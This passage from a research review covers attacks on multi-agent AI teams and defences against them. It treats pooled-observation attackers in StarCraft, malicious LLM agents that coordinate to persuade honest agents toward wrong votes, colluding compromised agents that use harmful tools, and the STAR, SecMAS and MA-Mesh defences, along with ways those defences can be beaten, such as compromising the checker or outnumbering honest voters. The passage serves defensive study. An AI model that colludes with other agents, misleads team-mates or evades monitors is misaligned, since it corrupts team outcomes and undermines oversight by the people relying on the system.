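This holds because a malicious unit that receives the others' observations can ignore them and act as it would have acted alone. The attackers therefore keep every plan they had when acting separately, and may gain better ones. The gain can be zero, and because the theorem is about the best possible plans, it doesn't guarantee that training will find a better one.

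Niu and colleagues compared the pooled attack with five earlier attacks, extended so that several malicious units act at once but each sees only its own surroundings. The pooled attack did slightly better in the experiments. The table gives the attackers' reward under the best of the five earlier attacks and then under the pooled attack. A higher reward means a worse result for the team.

| Map | Two attackers | Three attackers | Four attackers |
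|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s6z against 1c3s5z | 16.39 → 17.31 | 18.28 → 18.70 | 18.24 → 19.41 |
| 1c3s5z | 16.02 → 17.05 | 17.43 → 18.17 | 18.59 → 18.87 |
| 8m | 13.29 → 13.68 | 15.49 → 15.58 | 16.86 → 17.07 |
| MMM | 15.51 → 15.66 | 17.75 → 18.01 | 19.14 → 19.16 |

Pooling observations raised the reward in all twelve cases, by between 0.1% and 6.4%, and helped least on 8m and MMM. Adding one more attacker raised it more than pooling did in seven of the eight comparisons the table allows. On 8m, for example, two attackers that pooled their observations scored 13.68, while three that didn't scored 15.49. Most of the harm therefore comes from the number of units the team has lost rather than from the attackers sharing information.

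The main results are reported as rewards rather than win rates, so it is hard to judge how much these differences matter in a battle. An increase from 19.14 to 19.16 probably changes very few outcomes. Niu and colleagues also describe two modes of the attack that do somewhat less damage but are harder to detect.

The healthy units had never trained with malicious team-mates, so the results don't apply to WALL or IBAL. IBAL would be more interesting to test, because its teams have practised with several members forced to retreat. But a malicious unit can also stay with the team and mislead the others.

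### Attackers that support each other in a discussion

In a team of language models, each agent is a program that runs a large language model. The agents work together by exchanging text, so a malicious agent can do harm just by convincing the others.

In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested cooperative attacks on teams of five agents that discuss a multiple-choice question for three rounds and then vote. The attacker controls two of the five and wants the team to choose a particular wrong answer. Two votes can't beat three, so if the honest agents start out agreeing on the right answer, the attacker has to get at least one of them to switch.

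Luo and colleagues compared independent attackers with cooperative ones. In both groups, the attackers all argue for the same wrong answer and can read messages from other agents. A cooperative attacker also takes account of how convincing its ally's last argument was, and either backs that argument or offers a new one. The comparison therefore measures what the attackers gain from adapting to each other rather than from sharing a goal.

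The questions came from three standard tests, with 400 from each: MMLU for general knowledge, CSQA for common sense and LogiQA for logic. The table shows the share the teams answered correctly, averaged over the three tests.

| Model behind the agents | Independent attackers | Cooperative attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 29.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.1% | 16.9% |
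| Mean | 35.7% | 30.3% |

Cooperation between attackers lowered the teams' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average, but most of this comes from GPT-5-Nano, whose teams lost 11.6 points. The difference for GPT-3.5-Turbo is small enough that it could be due to chance. Its teams already failed on more than four in five questions against independent attackers, so cooperating attackers could do little more damage. None of the three models was a leading one in 2026, and Luo and colleagues note that they did not test more expensive models.

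As in the StarCraft battles, several attackers do more harm when they coordinate than when they act separately. The Qwen-Plus teams also got worse from one round of discussion to the next, which suggests that the attackers did much of their damage by changing honest agents' minds.

### One compromised agent or two

Unlike these two studies, *TAMAS*, a set of tests by Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), includes both single attackers and groups of attackers in teams of language models. Each team has four agents with different jobs in education, finance, healthcare, law or news. In a legal team, for example, one agent looks up precedents and another drafts documents. The agents can use simulated tools, some of which do harm, such as one that promotes articles designed to cause outrage.

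In one attack, a single compromised agent gives false or useless results. In another, two compromised agents work together towards a harmful outcome. Kavathekar and colleagues ran 50 tasks per attack with each of ten language models. The table shows their results for three ways of organising the team, averaged over the models.

| How the team works | One compromised agent succeeds | Both colluding agents succeed | At least one colluding agent uses its harmful tool |
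|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns the work | 44% | 4% | 22% |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 47% | 13% | 34% |
| Each agent chooses who goes next | 47% | 3% | 22% |

The attacks by one agent and by two colluding agents have different conditions for success, so the apparent result that two are much less dangerous than one may be misleading. The single agent succeeds if it misleads the team or makes the task fail, which it can do by returning nonsense. The colluding agents succeed only if both use their harmful tools, so the attack counts as a failure if only one does, even though its tool may have done damage.

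The last column relaxes that condition but still counts only the use of a harmful tool, not every ruined task. The figures also contain at least one error. For teams using Llama-3.1-8B in a fixed order, the reported rate is 34% for both agents succeeding but only 20% for at least one succeeding, which is impossible. The TAMAS results therefore can't show whether a second compromised agent makes an attack worse. A better test would give one, two and three compromised agents the same harmful goal and count success the same way each time.

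Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that did nothing harmful itself and only tried to persuade the others. It failed with every model and every kind of team they tested. This seems to conflict with the results of Luo and colleagues, whose attackers changed the outcome of a vote mainly by arguing. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent has more reason to accept a team-mate's argument about a logic question it is unsure of than to use a harmful tool because a team-mate recommends it.

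### Correcting messages before they spread

Luo and colleagues' defence, which they call STAR, checks what the agents write after each round. A language model reads each agent's message sentence by sentence. It judges whether each sentence is factually correct, gives its confidence in that judgement and writes a correction for any sentence it considers wrong. The agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for its wrong sentences:

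$$\Omega_i = \sum_{m} \mathbb{1}[\text{sentence } m \text{ is wrong}] \cdot \rho_{i,m}$$

Here $\rho_{i,m}$ is the checker's confidence, between 0 and 1, in its judgement of agent $i$'s sentence $m$. If the score is above 0.3, STAR adds the corrections to the message before the other agents read it, and leaves the suspect out of the final vote.

In one example, the question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer is "concert", and the attacker argues for "building". Its first two sentences describe how a stadium's lighting and sound systems depend on power, and the checker accepts both. The third concludes that the building's need for electricity matters most. The checker marks this sentence as wrong with a confidence of only 0.40, which still exceeds the threshold.

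With STAR, the teams answered 70.0% of the questions correctly against independent attackers and 69.6% against cooperative ones, so cooperation barely helped the attackers. G-Safeguard, which uses the pattern of communication to find suspicious agents and then isolates them, was the best of the four alternative defences. With it, the teams answered 59.3% correctly against cooperative attackers, and it did better than STAR on some of the logic questions.

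Luo and colleagues also tested the two parts of STAR separately against cooperative attackers:

| Defence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Leaving suspects out of the vote | 42.5% |
| Correcting messages | 62.7% |
| Both | 69.6% |

Most of the defence's benefit comes from correction, because leaving suspects out of the vote can come too late. If two attackers have already persuaded two of the three honest agents, removing the attackers still leaves two votes for the wrong answer and one for the right answer. If the honest agents read the correction before they change their minds, they keep their majority.

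STAR roughly doubles the text the models process. In a test with seven agents, three of them malicious, it worked about as well as it did with five agents.

Under this strict threshold, one wrong sentence can exclude an agent, and honest agents make mistakes too. Luo and colleagues report that STAR identified more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting, but this figure doesn't count honest agents that it wrongly suspected. The defence also depends on a checker that the attacker can't control. The checker helps the whole team, and an attacker that compromised it could use its corrections to replace true statements with false ones.

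### Choosing the answer that most agents support

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies teams in which a manager divides a task into parts and gives each part to a group of agents with the same role. The agents in a group answer without reading each other's answers, and the manager then combines them. Malicious agents therefore can't persuade the others, and can succeed only by influencing how the manager combines the answers.

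Wang, Chen and Gong's rule for combining answers, SecMAS, picks the answer that agrees best with many of the others. It works as follows for a group of $m$ agents, of which at most $f$ are malicious:

1. Turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding.
2. Compare every pair of answers by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and lower for answers with less similar meanings.
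3. For each answer, add up its similarities to the $m - f - 2$ answers most like it.
4. Choose the answer with the highest total.

Suppose two of ten agents are malicious, so each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its six closest neighbours. The honest answers have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The two malicious answers are identical and have a similarity of 0.3 to the honest ones. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. A malicious answer has only one close neighbour, so it scores 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 and loses.

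The rule comes with a guarantee. It assumes that each honest answer is probably close in meaning to the correct one. If the similarity between them is above $1 - \epsilon$ for all the honest answers, the similarity between the chosen answer and the correct one is above

$$1 - C^2 \epsilon, \qquad C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m - f - 2}{m - 2f - 1}}$$

This guarantee holds whether the chosen answer is honest or malicious. A malicious answer can be chosen, but only if it is similar enough to the honest ones. A second guarantee limits how close the chosen answer can be to the one the attacker wanted.

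The formula works only if $m$ is greater than $2f + 1$, which means that the honest agents must outnumber the malicious ones by at least two. A group of ten can therefore include up to four malicious agents, but the guarantee gets weaker as their number grows. This is what it gives for a group of ten if every honest answer has a similarity above 0.98 to the correct one:

| Malicious agents | Neighbours that count | Guaranteed similarity to the correct answer |
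|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

With four malicious agents, the rule can fail in practice. In the example above, an honest answer would score 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, while a malicious one would have three identical neighbours and score 3 + 0.3 = 3.3, so it would win even though six of the ten agents are honest. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which isn't useful when honest answers differ that much.

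SecMAS would also be a poor choice for the five-agent discussions that Luo and colleagues studied. With two malicious agents out of five, SecMAS scores each answer against only one neighbour, so two identical false answers would get a perfect score of 1. A simple majority vote would do better, as long as the honest agents agreed.

Wang, Chen and Gong tested the rule on 500 tasks from the same five fields as TAMAS. Each team had four groups of ten agents. The attacker controlled two agents in one randomly chosen group and could practise on a copy of the system to find answers that worked. When the manager just summarised all the answers, even an attacker with very little information about the real system made the teams working on news give a wrong final answer in 61% of tasks, and the answer the attacker wanted in 49%. With SecMAS, the attacks almost never succeeded, even when the attacker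 knew the rule, the manager's model and all the honest answers.

These tests suited the rule in some ways. $f$ was set to the true number of malicious agents, which a designer would normally have to guess. When the attackers pushed a chosen answer, it differed substantially from the correct one. A contract that gives a deadline of 30 days instead of 60 may have almost the same embedding as the correct version, in which case the guarantee would offer no protection. The rule also can't help if the honest agents all make the same mistake.

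### Replacing an agent that fails

A team can also repair itself by giving a failing agent's job to another agent. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026), which is separate from the work on Wolfpack, WALL and IBAL, builds this into teams of language models. Each agent has a monitor that relays its messages. The monitors also judge other agents' work by what their roles require. For example, a tester's monitor might check whether a programmer's code is fit to test.

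If the work isn't good enough, the monitor sends it back with comments. If the agent keeps failing or doesn't answer in time, a separate manager creates a new agent for the same role with revised instructions. The rest of the team carries on.

Lee, Kim and Woo tested MA-Mesh on two kinds of software development, a test of tool use and difficult science questions. They stopped agents at random, scrambled their instructions and corrupted their outputs. With all three faults together, MA-Mesh teams completed 50% of the tasks on average, compared with 59% without faults. An earlier defence, which adds agents to question and inspect the others' work, fell from 52% to 5%.

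The team needs both the checks by other agents and the replacements. On the web development tasks, MA-Mesh completed 50% under the combined faults. It completed 18% without the checks, and only 4% without replacement, when the broken agent had to fix the errors that the checks found.

In a separate test, an outside attacker inserted misleading text into the agents' instructions or outputs. MA-Mesh teams completed 53% of the software tasks on average, compared with 8% for teams with the earlier defence. The monitors always detected agents that had stopped, but when the attacker altered outputs, they identified only 56% to 60% of the affected agents, because plausible false work is harder to detect.

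These tests involve random faults and a single outside attacker, not several malicious agents that approve each other's work. Lee, Kim and Woo also assume that the monitors and the manager that replaces agents keep working throughout, but these are the team's helpers, which a Wolfpack attacker would target next.

None of the five studies chooses its targets because they help a particular victim, so none tests the Wolfpack idea in teams of language models. Researchers could test it by recording which team-mates correct a failing agent and then compromising those team-mates in a new run, much as they could in StarCraft. Against MA-Mesh, the attacker might not need to predict who will help, because the team's written specification lists which agents check which.
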